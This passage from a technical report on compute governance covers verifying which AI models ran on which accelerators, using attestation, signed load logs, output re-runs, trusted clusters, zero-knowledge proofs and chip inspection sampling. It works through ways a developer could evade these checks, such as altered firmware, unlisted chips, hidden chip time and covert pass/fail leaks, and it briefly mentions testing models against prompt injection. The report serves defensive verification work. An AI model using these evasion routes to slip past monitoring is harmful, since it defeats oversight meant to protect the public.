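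In a cloud, withholding the keys stops unapproved software from reading the customer's data. This would not stop a prover that owns the model, since it already has the weights and can load them on other hardware. The verifier would notice only that it had no evidence of what some of the prover's chips were doing. The rule against a second copy would still help a log service by preventing the prover from running two versions of the log under one identity.

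Several companies combine the reports into a single result. Intel's service, for example, checks the processor's evidence, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and returns both results in one signed token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no token, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. A verifier with its own software and stored copies of the reference values would be less exposed to such failures, but it would still need up-to-date revocation lists.

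*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a standard format for a combined attestation result from an Intel virtual machine and NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. The draft assumes that the hardware doesn't change after setup, so the system must stop anyone from adding a GPU while it is running. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. A large model split over eight chips depends on such links, so the evidence for it would have to cover them too.

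Newer hardware provides some of what this would take. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for network cards, for the BlueField-3 data processor and for the switch chips that connect GPUs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the GPUs can encrypt their NVLink traffic. For an eight-chip server, the processor could collect a report *Rᵢ* from each accelerator, each covering the same nonce, and sign

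Sign(*N* ‖ *H*(*R*₁ ‖ *R*₂ ‖ … ‖ *R*₈))

The verifier could then check that the eight identities were all different and that every report was fresh. The signature alone would not prove that the eight chips were in the same server, since the processor could have collected the reports over a network. To prove that, each report would also have to identify the encrypted links its chip was using, so that the verifier could match the two ends of every link.

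### Measured costs

Schambach and colleagues took an average of 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel processor and an H200 GPU together. Attesting the program as well took another 0.015 seconds. These times exclude network delays, because the checking software ran on the same machine. They also exclude some checks, because Intel's library could not verify the signature of the pre-production processor, and the software skipped GPU measurements it did not recognise.

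Hourly attestation looks practical. A fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 28 reports a second. At 1.16 seconds per report, the verifier would have about 32 checks running at any moment. If a chip did no other work during its attestation, it would lose about 28 seconds a day, or 0.03% of its time.

Confidential mode itself costs more, since it encrypts traffic between devices:

| Task | Hardware | Loss of speed |
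|---|---|---|
| Running a model, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Running a model, tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Running a model, tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Running a model, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Running a small model | One H200 | 35–63% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a paper by employees of the company Confidential.ai. The paper compares the same machine with confidential mode on and off. With standard software, most of the performance loss came from a small delay on every command to the GPU and from the GPU waiting while each new token was copied back to the host. Bundling the commands and copying the tokens in the background removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU. With several GPUs, the overhead of encrypting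 NVLink traffic remained, which is why training loses more performance.

The H200 figures are from Schambach and colleagues, who used an 8-billion-parameter model with short inputs and outputs. The GPU finishes such work quickly, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. The two studies used different GPUs, models and software, but both point to communication between devices as the cause of the slowdown.

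Confidential mode also makes models slower to load. The Blackwell benchmark measured encrypted transfers to the GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without it. At those speeds, a 17.5 GB shard would take between 1.8 and 5 seconds to load instead of 0.3. This is a minor delay for a model that stays in memory for days, but it would matter to an operator who swaps models every few minutes.

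The chip's own firmware could record and sign log entries without confidential mode. Binding reports from several devices together would require a protected connection between them, and nobody has measured the overhead of a connection that authenticates traffic without encrypting it.

### From the present state to a history

Attestation shows a device's state at one moment, so Xia and Yu's draft requires a new attestation after any change. Suppose a company installs altered firmware on Tuesday, runs a suspended model, and restores the approved firmware on Wednesday. On Thursday the chip would pass every check on its current state, but the load log is supposed to show what happened on Tuesday.

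The chain value that the chip signs on Thursday is also part of its present state, since it is simply a number in the chip's memory. It is evidence about Tuesday only if the number could have reached its current value in just one way, by the approved firmware adding one correct record at a time. The firmware, with help from the hardware, must therefore guarantee that:

- no other firmware can write to the memory that holds the entry number and chain value;
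- the chip cannot run models under other firmware, or else it counts the time it spends doing so;
- the firmware records every load before the model runs, whichever way the weights arrived;
- the entry number and chain value survive restarts and updates, and nobody can set them back.

If these conditions have held since the log began, the log behind Thursday's chain value is correct and complete, because the chain started from an agreed value and every change since then added a correct record. If any condition ever failed, even a perfect report on Thursday could not reveal it. Current accelerators don't meet these conditions for models because they have no such log.

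Frequent attestation can partly make up for doubts about the hardware. If each report included a count of the chip's restarts, the same count at nine o'clock and at ten would mean that the chip had not started other firmware in between. Someone could still have altered the firmware while it was running, though that is harder than starting the chip with a different version.

Deriving the attestation key partly from the firmware's measurements, as the H100 does, would also help, because different firmware would then give the chip a different key. Altered firmware could not sign records as the approved version, although it might still damage the stored log or omit model loads.

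However, a legitimate firmware update also changes the key. The old firmware could make a final entry containing the new version's digest, and the new firmware could continue the chain from there. The verifier could link the two keys to the same chip because the chip's permanent identity key signs the certificates for both.

If someone discovers a flaw in the logging firmware, the firmware digest in each load record shows which entries are in doubt. Installing a corrected version protects future records but does not make the old ones reliable, since the prover may have known about the flaw before anyone else. The roots that witnesses already hold would still prevent the prover from rewriting old entries, but they could not reveal loads that the flawed firmware failed to record.

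If the maker revokes a chip's certificate in June, a record signed in March may still be genuine, but the verifier needs evidence that it was signed then. The verifier can get this from dated roots held by witnesses. It should also keep the certificates and revocation responses it received at the time, because a query in June returns only the current status.

The verifier also needs to know why a certificate was revoked. When NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind a VBIOS's reference values, it includes the reason in the result. If NVIDIA merely replaced the certificate, the old records are still good evidence. If somebody stole the certificate's key, they could have signed false reference values that made altered firmware look approved, and the verifier would have to recheck every report that relied on values signed with that key.

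## Checking the log against declared deployments

The prover declares which models it deployed, on which chips and between which dates, and the verifier checks this declaration against the logs. Baker and colleagues divide such work into checking whether the declared uses were real and allowed, and checking whether the prover left any out. A load log helps with both because it shows which weights the chips held and how much chip time the declaration doesn't cover.

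### The verifier's procedure

Once a month, say, the verifier would go through six steps:

1. It matches the chips that sent logs to the chip directory, the list of which accelerators exist and who holds each one. A listed chip that sent nothing may be broken, sold or hidden. If an unlisted chip sent a log, the directory is incomplete.
2. It checks every signature, recomputes each chip's chain, and confirms that the entry numbers continue from last month's without a gap. The fleet of 100,000 chips from the earlier example makes 60 million records a month. At an assumed 10,000 signatures a second, one processor core could check them in under two hours.
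3. It combines the shard digests into roots and looks up each root in the model registry. The root may belong to an approved model, a suspended one or none that the registry lists. Some shards may not combine at all, because the records for the rest of the set are missing.
4. It compares the load periods with the declared deployments, in both directions. A load outside every declared deployment needs an explanation, and so does a deployment with too few loads. If a company says that 70,000 chips served its customers but only 50,000 held the model, some of the answers may have come from chips outside the directory.
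5. It adds up the time that no declared deployment, repair or idle period covers.
6. It challenges the prover to produce the weights behind each unknown digest. MIRI's design uses the same kind of challenge for recorded network traffic, and a prover who can't produce data that matches the digest has failed outright.

### A month's account

In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days. Suppose the first five steps give this result:

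| Use | Chip-days | Share | Same as this many chips all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,100,000 | 70% | 70,000 |
| Model B | 720,000 | 24% | 24,000 |
| Idle or in repair | 120,000 | 4% | 4,000 |
| Unexplained | 60,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 100% | 100,000 |

The last 2% amounts to 2,000 chips, enough to run 250 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model day and night at eight chips per copy. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so a prover who left a gap this size every month could reach that scale.

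The verifier should look at which chips and which hours are missing, not only at the total. The 60,000 chip-days could be 2,000 neighbouring chips that were missing all month, which could have worked together on one large job. They could also be 14.4 hours missing from each of the 100,000 chips, which looks more like a slow firmware update. A careful prover could spread a hidden job out to look like scattered faults, but many jobs run badly when their chips keep changing.

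The table also counts only what the chips held, not how much work they did. A chip with model A in its memory all day might have spent half the day on something that the firmware never recognised as a model. To look for this, the verifier can compare the chips' time with the work that the prover says they did. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this, which in chip-days is

chip-days accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-day × utilisation)

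Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose model A has 70 billion parameters and needs about 140 billion operations per token. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the peak speed that Shavit uses for an H100, and 30% utilisation, a chip would process about 185 million tokens a day. If the company's records show 350 trillion tokens for the month, processing them would take about 1.89 million chip-days. The log shows 2.1 million chip-days for model A, so about 210,000 are unaccounted for.

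But at 27% utilisation, the same tokens would account for all 2.1 million. A three-point error in the estimate therefore matters more than the table's entire unexplained row, and Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. Assuming a high figure would make an honest company with slow software seem to be hiding something, while assuming a low one would give a company with fast software time it need not explain. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation achieved in practice on similar work, and helping honest provers reach it.

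The prover could also exaggerate the work by counting the same answers several times, or by submitting code with calculations that the chips never ran. The verifier can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect calculations that never ran to be harder to find.

### Innocent causes, tolerances and escalation

Much of a 2% gap could have innocent causes. Technicians may remove chips for repair without updating the records, or a team may start using a quantised version of model B before anyone registers it. After a power failure, the log can't show exactly when each load ended. Suppose the maintenance records explain 28,000 of the 60,000 chip-days and the unregistered version of model B explains 21,000. A power failure across the whole site, with about an hour and a half in doubt on each chip, explains another 6,000. That leaves 5,000 chip-days unexplained, equivalent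 to 167 chips for the whole month.

An unknown digest can also have an innocent cause, such as a memory error that flips one bit of a shard before the chip hashes it. The digest will then match no file that the prover has. A trusted cluster could test this explanation by trying every possible single-bit flip in the registered shard. A 17.5 GB shard has 140 billion bits, and a GPU could try them all within hours.

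MIRI's paper points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or faulty checking software. The log deters nobody if the prover can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. The paper cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

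The parties would need to test the system before relying on it, to learn which faults are common. Nobody has measured the fault rates of a load log in a real fleet, so any fault tolerance threshold chosen today would be a guess. The prover also has a reason to let faults accumulate during the test, because if a high fault rate were accepted as normal, it could hide more cheating among the faults later.

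The tolerance for unexplained chip time should depend on what a prover could do with that time as well as on how often chips fail. It should also limit the total over long periods, because a prover allowed 5,000 unexplained chip-days every month could collect 60,000 in a year. Baker and colleagues add that small violations of different kinds can combine into a large one, and suggest setting each threshold lower. If using 2,000 chips for a month would be a serious violation, the parties might allow only 1,000 chips' worth of unexplained time on known chips and 1,000 hidden chips.

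A percentage makes sense for missing time but not for every finding. The prover should have to explain each load of a suspended model, however short. Each failed signature check or chain mismatch should also be investigated individually, since ordinary repairs and restarts shouldn't cause either.

When a finding remains unexplained, Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate the finding, apply more intrusive checks to a small part of the fleet, demand that some clusters pause, and finally impose partial penalties. For the 5,000 chip-days, it might first ask for the job records for those chips and then interview the staff who ran them. If the answers were inconsistent, it could have inspectors examine some of the chips. A pause would be justified only if the evidence kept pointing to a hidden job. MIRI's paper says the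 parties should agree on such a procedure in advance and ensure it ends in a finding of either error or malice, but it doesn't specify the stages.

A cloud customer, rather than the owner of the chips, may have loaded an unregistered model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations that they could reasonably have noticed. The customer is probably to blame if the cloud company reports it promptly, but the company may be complicit if it says nothing.

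### Applying the log to the four claims

If the prover claims that only approved models ran, every root in a clean log would be in the registry, and the models' load periods, idle time and repairs would together cover the whole month. In the example, the verifier could conclude only that approved models occupied 94% of the fleet's time, that the chips were idle or in repair for 4%, and that 2% was unaccounted for. To accept the prover's claim, the verifier would have to resolve the 2%, trust that the firmware hashed the weights the chips used, and know what the chips exempt from logging were doing.

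The log provides part of the evidence that the deployed model is the one evaluators tested. It shows that the chips serving customers held weights with the root *r*. The verifier can connect the evaluators' results to those weights only if the evaluators recorded the same root. The verifier also needs evidence from the host about the system prompt, filters and tools, and some test that the answers came from the weights in the log.

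The claim that a named model did not run between two dates is much harder to support. The verifier must explain every unknown digest, because any of them could be a slightly altered copy of the model. It must also explain nearly all of the missing time. Running the model on one eight-chip server for four hours takes only 1.3 chip-days, so the 5,000 chip-days still missing after the investigation are enough for 3,750 such runs. Realistically, the verifier could conclude that the model did not run on more than a certain number of chips for more than a certain time. That might satisfy a state worried about mass deployment by a rival, but not a regulator who has banned all use of a dangerous model.

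By contrast, a single genuine record can prove that a model was loaded before its release, if a witness held a root covering that record before the release date. Gaps elsewhere in the log don't weaken this evidence. The record can't show whether the model was being used or tested, although a month on 2,000 chips would be hard to explain as a safety test. To find out, the verifier could ask for access records showing which staff sent requests and for what work, or interview some of those staff.

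### What the log cannot show

A load record doesn't include prompts, outputs or a statement of purpose, so it looks the same whether a company uses an approved model to plan a cyberattack or to answer customers. MIRI's paper describes the forbidden use of an approved model as the most challenging violation to detect. It assumes that a system able to catch this violation could also catch unapproved models. The reverse doesn't hold for a load log, which is best at finding unapproved models but can't show how an approved one was used.

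The log also covers only chips in the directory, so even a perfect log from 100,000 listed chips cannot rule out the same model running on unlisted ones. Shavit warns that people can copy a trained model's weights undetected and run them even on consumer GPUs, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it. When he wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, many without the security features that logging needs.

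Baker and colleagues observe that a rational prover will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. A very good log would give a prover who wants to use a suspended model more reason to look for hidden chips.

### Re-running sampled outputs

The verifier can test whether the logged model produced particular outputs by running it again on the same inputs:

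1. As the prover answers requests, it stores each prompt and answer with the settings needed to repeat the calculation. It gives the verifier a digest of each stored item straight away, before it can know which ones the verifier will choose.
2. Later, the verifier chooses some items at random.
3. The prover brings those items and the model's weights to a trusted cluster. The cluster checks the items against their digests, and checks that the weights give the root in the load records of the chips that answered.
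4. The cluster runs the model again and compares the new answers with the stored ones.

An honest prover may fail this test, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Baker and colleagues list several reasons and a remedy for each. A model's output usually depends partly on random numbers, so the prover has to record the random seeds. Some models contain many "experts", and which ones are used depends partly on the other requests being processed at the same time, so the cluster has to repeat the whole batch. Chips also round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Doing the arithmetic in whole numbers removes this difference.

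MIRI's paper argues that the prover can keep its usual arithmetic if it records enough detail. The cluster would need a record of the type of chip, the exact weights, how the prover split the model over its chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the service is running. The author has built a program that reproduces the rounding of one small model, Qwen3 4B, without using the same type of chip, but it isn't yet fast enough for routine use. The alternative is to accept small differences and judge them statistically. The paper cites one such method, DiFR, which can still detect whether the prover used a different quantisation.

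Checking every answer would cost as much as running the service, so the verifier has to rely on samples. If a fraction *p* of the recorded answers came from some other model, and every check of such an answer reveals it, then *n* random checks find at least one with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a substitution that affects 1% of answers. It needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance of detecting one that affects 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on the size of the service. But the verifier will probably miss much rarer violations. If 200 answers out of a billion came from a suspended model, 3,000 checks would have only a 0.06% chance of finding one of them.

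A more serious problem is that a prover could leave the forbidden requests out of its records. If the service is public, the verifier could buy access under another name and later ask the prover to produce those requests from its records. The verifier couldn't do this with a company's internal service, so it would need an independent count of the traffic, or would have to compare the recorded answers with the chips' total working time, which depends on uncertain estimates of utilisation.

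The prover might also produce its records without doing the computation they describe. Baker and colleagues consider a model built so that a program using much less compute can predict its answers. The prover would declare the compute needed for the full model, run the program instead and use the time saved for something else. Comparing intermediate results would make this harder too.

A different answer may also mean that the prover recorded the wrong settings or that the equipment failed, so the verifier should repeat the calculation before drawing any conclusion. MIRI's paper also considers the case where the verifier doesn't trust the accelerator that performs the rerun. A small, simple computer would send only the inputs to the accelerator, then compare the accelerator's result with the prover's answer. A compromised accelerator couldn't just copy that answer, because it would never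 receive it.

### What bare digests and load times reveal

In the checks described so far, the verifier sees every digest and load time. The prover may object, since these can be valuable even without the weights. Anyone can download a published model, compute its root and look for that root in a rival company's log. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that a digest hides data only if the data is too unpredictable to guess. A new model trained in secret is far too unpredictable to guess, but if a company quantises a published model with a standard tool, an outsider can repeat the process and compare the digests.

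Load times are informative even for models that nobody can identify. If an unknown root appears on eight chips in May and 5,000 in July, a launch is probably near. A sudden drop may mean that customers are leaving or that engineers have found a fault. If the company later publishes the weights, anyone with the old log can find out when it first used them.

A salted commitment prevents outsiders from recognising the model. The salt, *s*, is a random number of 256 bits. Instead of the shard digest *h*₃, the chip writes into its log

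*c* = *H*(*s* ‖ *h*₃)

Someone who suspects the shard belongs to a certain model can compute *h*₃ but can't test the guess without *s*. The prover still can't later claim to have loaded a different shard. To open the commitment, the prover reveals *s* and *h*₃, and anyone can recompute *c*. If the prover claims to have lost the salt, the verifier should treat this like missing weights, or provers could easily use lost salts as an excuse.

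If the prover used the same salt every time it loaded a particular model, the model's name would be hidden, but the verifier could still see it spread from eight chips to 5,000. Using a new salt for every load would make two loads of the same model look unrelated. Salts for all 60 million of the month's records would take up only 1.9 GB. The log could hide the model's size and number of shards in the same way.

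With new salts, the verifier can no longer look up the digests in the registry. It can still check the signatures, entry numbers and chains, because the chip computes these over the committed values. Somebody who has the salts must do the registry lookup, and the verifier can't simply leave that to the prover.

### Checking secrets in a trusted cluster

A trusted cluster can do this part of the check without showing the digests to the verifier. The verifier supplies the committed records, and the prover supplies the salts and digests. The cluster opens the commitments, combines the digests into roots, looks up the roots in the registry and adds up the time. It then reports the totals, or only whether they are within the agreed limits. It needs no accelerators and never receives any weights. An ordinary computer could process the month's 60 million records in minutes.

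The cluster needs the weights to check unknown digests and sampled outputs. Shavit describes a procedure for training records that would also work here. The verifier supplies the digests, and the prover supplies the data. The cluster confirms that the data matches the digests, then runs the agreed test and outputs only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation. The cluster must have no outside connection and no permanent storage, and Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of accelerator to avoid differences between chips.

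Because the verifier fears false results and the prover fears theft, Baker and colleagues have the verifier supply and operate the computers while the prover controls the room around them. The prover can block radio signals, search people for storage devices as they leave, and make sure the screens show only what they should.

According to MIRI's paper, rival states are unlikely ever to agree to trust the same complex chip. Its design instead uses at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters receive the same data and run the same test inside the prover's building, and no result leaves unless their outputs match. To cheat the verifier, the prover would have to make the other clusters give the same false result as its own. However, a fault in any one cluster can stop the check.

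Even a pass-or-fail answer can leak one bit, so 256 answers could in principle leak a 256-bit encryption key, although leaking a 140 GB model this way would take more than a trillion. A cluster could also be rigged to send a signal by failing on purpose. MIRI's paper proposes that the parties agree on how many failures they will accept before they investigate the equipment itself. The prover can also insist on seeing the test programs in advance, but the verifier may want to keep some test questions secret because a prover who knew them could prepare its model to pass.

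### Certificates of a model's properties

The verifier can use the registry to check that a root belongs to an approved model, but it may also want to know why the model was approved. If the evaluators' report is secret, the verifier has to take the approval on trust. *Attestable Audit* proposes a certificate that links a digest to the results of an automated test without disclosing the data from which the digest was computed.

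The test program runs in a confidential virtual machine or a similar protected environment. It hashes the secret data, tests it, and has the hardware sign a statement that includes

(*h*, *T*, *v*)

where *h* is the digest of the data, *T* describes the test and *v* is the result. The test program must be public, so that the verifier can work out what its measurement should be and compare this with the signed one. Otherwise the prover could write a program that always gave good results.

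Imamura gives the example of a company with secret model weights that wants to prove how well its model resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The test program would run a standard set of attacks on a GPU in confidential mode, and the certificate would state the score. When the company deploys the model, the server attests to the digest of the weights, and a customer checks that the certificate has the same digest. The company needs only one certificate, however many servers run the model.

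With a load log, the chips' records would replace the server's statement. The test program would have to compute the digest in the log's canonical format. If the log uses salted commitments, a trusted cluster would have to confirm that the commitment and the certificate refer to the same root.

The main weakness is that the developer decides which certificates to show. A company could test 20 versions of a model, or run 20 different tests on one version, and present only the best result. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the certificates specify the tests in advance. A certificate is also weak evidence about a service with a different system prompt or additional tools.

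The certificates also depend on the security of the hardware. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current protected processors by tapping the memory connection with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could forge certificates, so a prover should not run the tests on its own machines. Imamura suggests a neutral host, such as a cloud company that gains nothing by cheating either side. If the manufacturer revokes the affected version of the hardware or its firmware, the developer has to repeat the test.

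The prototype is much simpler than the example. Running inside an Intel SGX enclave, it checked a Python script for common security faults and produced a signed statement of the result. Nobody has yet used it to test a model's weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that a statement about secret data is true without giving the data to anyone, even a trusted cluster. The verifier checks the proof mathematically and doesn't need to trust the hardware that produced it. The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the size of the calculation that the proof covers.

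Matching the log to the registry takes little computation. The prover would have to show that each commitment opens to a digest on the approved list. The cryptocurrency Zcash already uses similar proofs to hide which coins its users spend. For 60 million records a month, the prover would probably combine many records in each proof. Nobody has published such a system for model loads.

Proving that a model produced a given answer takes far more work. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, compares the existing systems. One, ZKML, needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. According to MIRI's paper, the zkLLM result was for 2,048 tokens on a single A100 GPU.

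At that speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, which is too few to prove every answer but enough to check random samples. MIRI's paper gives the example of a company with 200,000 GPUs that sets aside 100 of them for proofs. They would produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of these succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's recorded answers broke the rules. By the paper's estimate, each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, so the company would need 1,000 GPUs for the same result. That estimate assumes that a trend measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters also holds for much larger ones.

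The proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, because the proof systems use exact whole numbers while accelerators use floating-point numbers and round them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for checking answers but not for training, where the goal is to prove that the chips carried out a particular sequence of operations. Most of the proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a company may want to keep secret.

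A verifier would also want proofs about training, because they could show where the models in the registry came from. So far, no one has proved more than a single step of fine-tuning for a large model. The VeriLoRA system took about 250 seconds to prove one such step for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a full training run has many more steps, each much larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

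Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. The company would publish digests of its data, model design and starting weights before training, and digests of intermediate results during it. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between servers, so that the company couldn't invent the whole run. The proofs would cover the chips' floating-point arithmetic and keep the architecture secret. The researchers estimate that this would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, and they list 13 unsolved problems.

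## Deciding how many chips to inspect

Every check on a log assumes that the chip that produced it still works as built. A prover who had tampered with a chip could make it send a clean log while it ran a suspended model. Inspectors therefore have to examine some chips in person. They can't examine all of them, and the number they need to examine depends mainly on how few chips the prover would need to commit the violation.

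### What an inspector does

In Shavit's scheme, the verifier picks chips at random. It then either sends an inspector to the data centre or has the chips brought to a neutral site. A neutral site suits a prover who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building, and the prover can remove the storage drives before the servers leave. For each chip, the inspector would:

1. Check that the serial number is the one the verifier asked for. Makers often burn this number into the chip, so a computer can read it as well as a person. A match shows that the prover still has the chip and hasn't secretly sold it.
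2. Read the log on the chip. In a load log, the latest entry number and chain value should agree with what the chip last reported remotely.
3. Look for tampering, especially with the parts that stop the chip from running unsigned firmware.

Shavit expects inspectors to find tampering because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, particularly if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. A change made during manufacture would be harder to spot. Baker and colleagues list a related task, checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its design files, as an open research problem.

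Serial numbers on labels are weak evidence. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The office alleges that they set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspection after the real servers had left for China, and that one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The three men are presumed innocent.

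*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check whether the equipment works and whether anyone has tampered with its labels. It suggests using serial numbers as a quick screen, then switching a chip on and having it prove its identity with its cryptographic key. An inspector reading a load log would have to switch the chip on anyway.

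Avellar and Grunewald also propose ordering owners to send in particular chips at short notice. An owner might have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy, which would leave little time to bring it back from another country. The embassy would need secure storage and trained staff. This method could confirm where a chip was, but checking a load log would also require equipment to read it and examine the hardware.

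### The chip directory

The verifier draws its sample from the chip directory, so if a company has 1,000 unlisted chips, the chance of drawing one is zero, however many inspections the verifier carries out. Unlisted chips also send no logs, and their working time is not recorded in any accounts.

Shavit proposes starting the directory at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient AI training needs. Monitors would count the chips there and follow them through cutting, packaging and sale. If any disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this would give every company in the chain a strong reason to prevent diversion. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its serial number to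 that owner, who would have to report any later sale or damage.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to move, and warns that a directory of chips may become merely symbolic without routine checks. The inspections for tampering would provide some of these checks, because an owner who had sold a chip couldn't produce it for inspection.

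To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to start from the places where chips might be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random visits to data centres and factories to look for unregistered clusters and unregistered production, respectively. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors concentrated on known facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

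Chips already in use are the hardest to list, because nobody tracked them from the factory. The closest public equivalent to a directory is a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so a few owners could supply most of the entries. But the figures exclude smuggled chips, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 NVIDIA A100s and H100s into China in 2024, as many chips as the whole fleet in the running example.

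A chip's owner may also not be its user. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. To check a claim by either developer, the verifier would need to know which chips that developer had rented and when, so the directory or the cloud companies' records would have to include this.

Between inspections, the verifier could check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a server at a known location. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on H100s and that NVIDIA is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. However, the method can't track chips in transit or in storage, and someone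 who took over one of the servers could fake the timings.

### Shavit's sampling formula

Shavit worked out how many chips a verifier must inspect to catch a forbidden training run. Let *H* be the number of operations in the run, *a* the number one chip can do in a day, and *T* the run's length in days. The prover owns *C* chips, and each takes an average of *f* snapshots of its weights a day. The verifier inspects *s* chips in every monitoring period of *T*ₘ days and wants to catch the run with probability *p*.

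1. The prover needs at least *n* = *H*/(*aT*) chips to finish in time.
2. A randomly drawn chip is one of these with probability *n*/*C*.
3. It has taken at least one snapshot during a monitoring period with probability 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). In later periods this becomes more likely, so using the first period is cautious.
4. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability *q* = (*n*/*C*)(1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).
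5. The run lasts for *T*/*T*ₘ periods, so the verifier makes *sT*/*T*ₘ inspections. They all miss with probability (1 − *q*)^(*sT*/*T*ₘ).

Setting this last probability equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)) × (*T*ₘ/*T*)

One entry in Shavit's results covers a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations by an owner of 100,000 H100s:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
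| Operations per chip per day | 10¹⁵ × 86,400 | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chips needed for a one-year run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 365) | 314 |
| Chance of drawing one of them | 314 ÷ 100,000 | 0.314% |
| Chance that it has a snapshot | 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) | 95% |
| Chance that one inspection finds evidence | 0.314% × 95% | 0.298% |
| Inspections a year for 90% detection | log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298) | 771 |

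That is about 63 inspections a month. Shavit's caption gives *T* as 30 days, but this must be the monitoring period, because the result requires a year-long run.

A 90% chance of detection requires about 2.3/*q* inspections in total, as long as *q* is small. That number doubles if the owner has twice as many chips or if the forbidden run needs half as many.

A prover can't gain much by changing the number of chips it uses. A run on half as many chips would take twice as long, giving inspectors twice as many chances to detect it, and Shavit calculates that stretching a run this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely if the total computation stays the same.

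If the legal limit is *H* operations, a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the prover could have stopped before reaching *H*. Shavit therefore promises the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least 2*H* operations.

### Inspectors for the whole world

In 2023, Shavit used the formula to illustrate how large a global inspectorate might need to be. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. Catching that run with 90% probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

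The world has since passed that number of chips. Quarterly sales estimates by Epoch AI add up to about 11 million AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2024, though many were slower than an H100. If the verifier were equally likely to select any chip, a prover would use its fastest ones, because it would need fewer of them. The verifier can remove this advantage by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. The number of inspections then depends on the world's total computing power rather than the number of chips.

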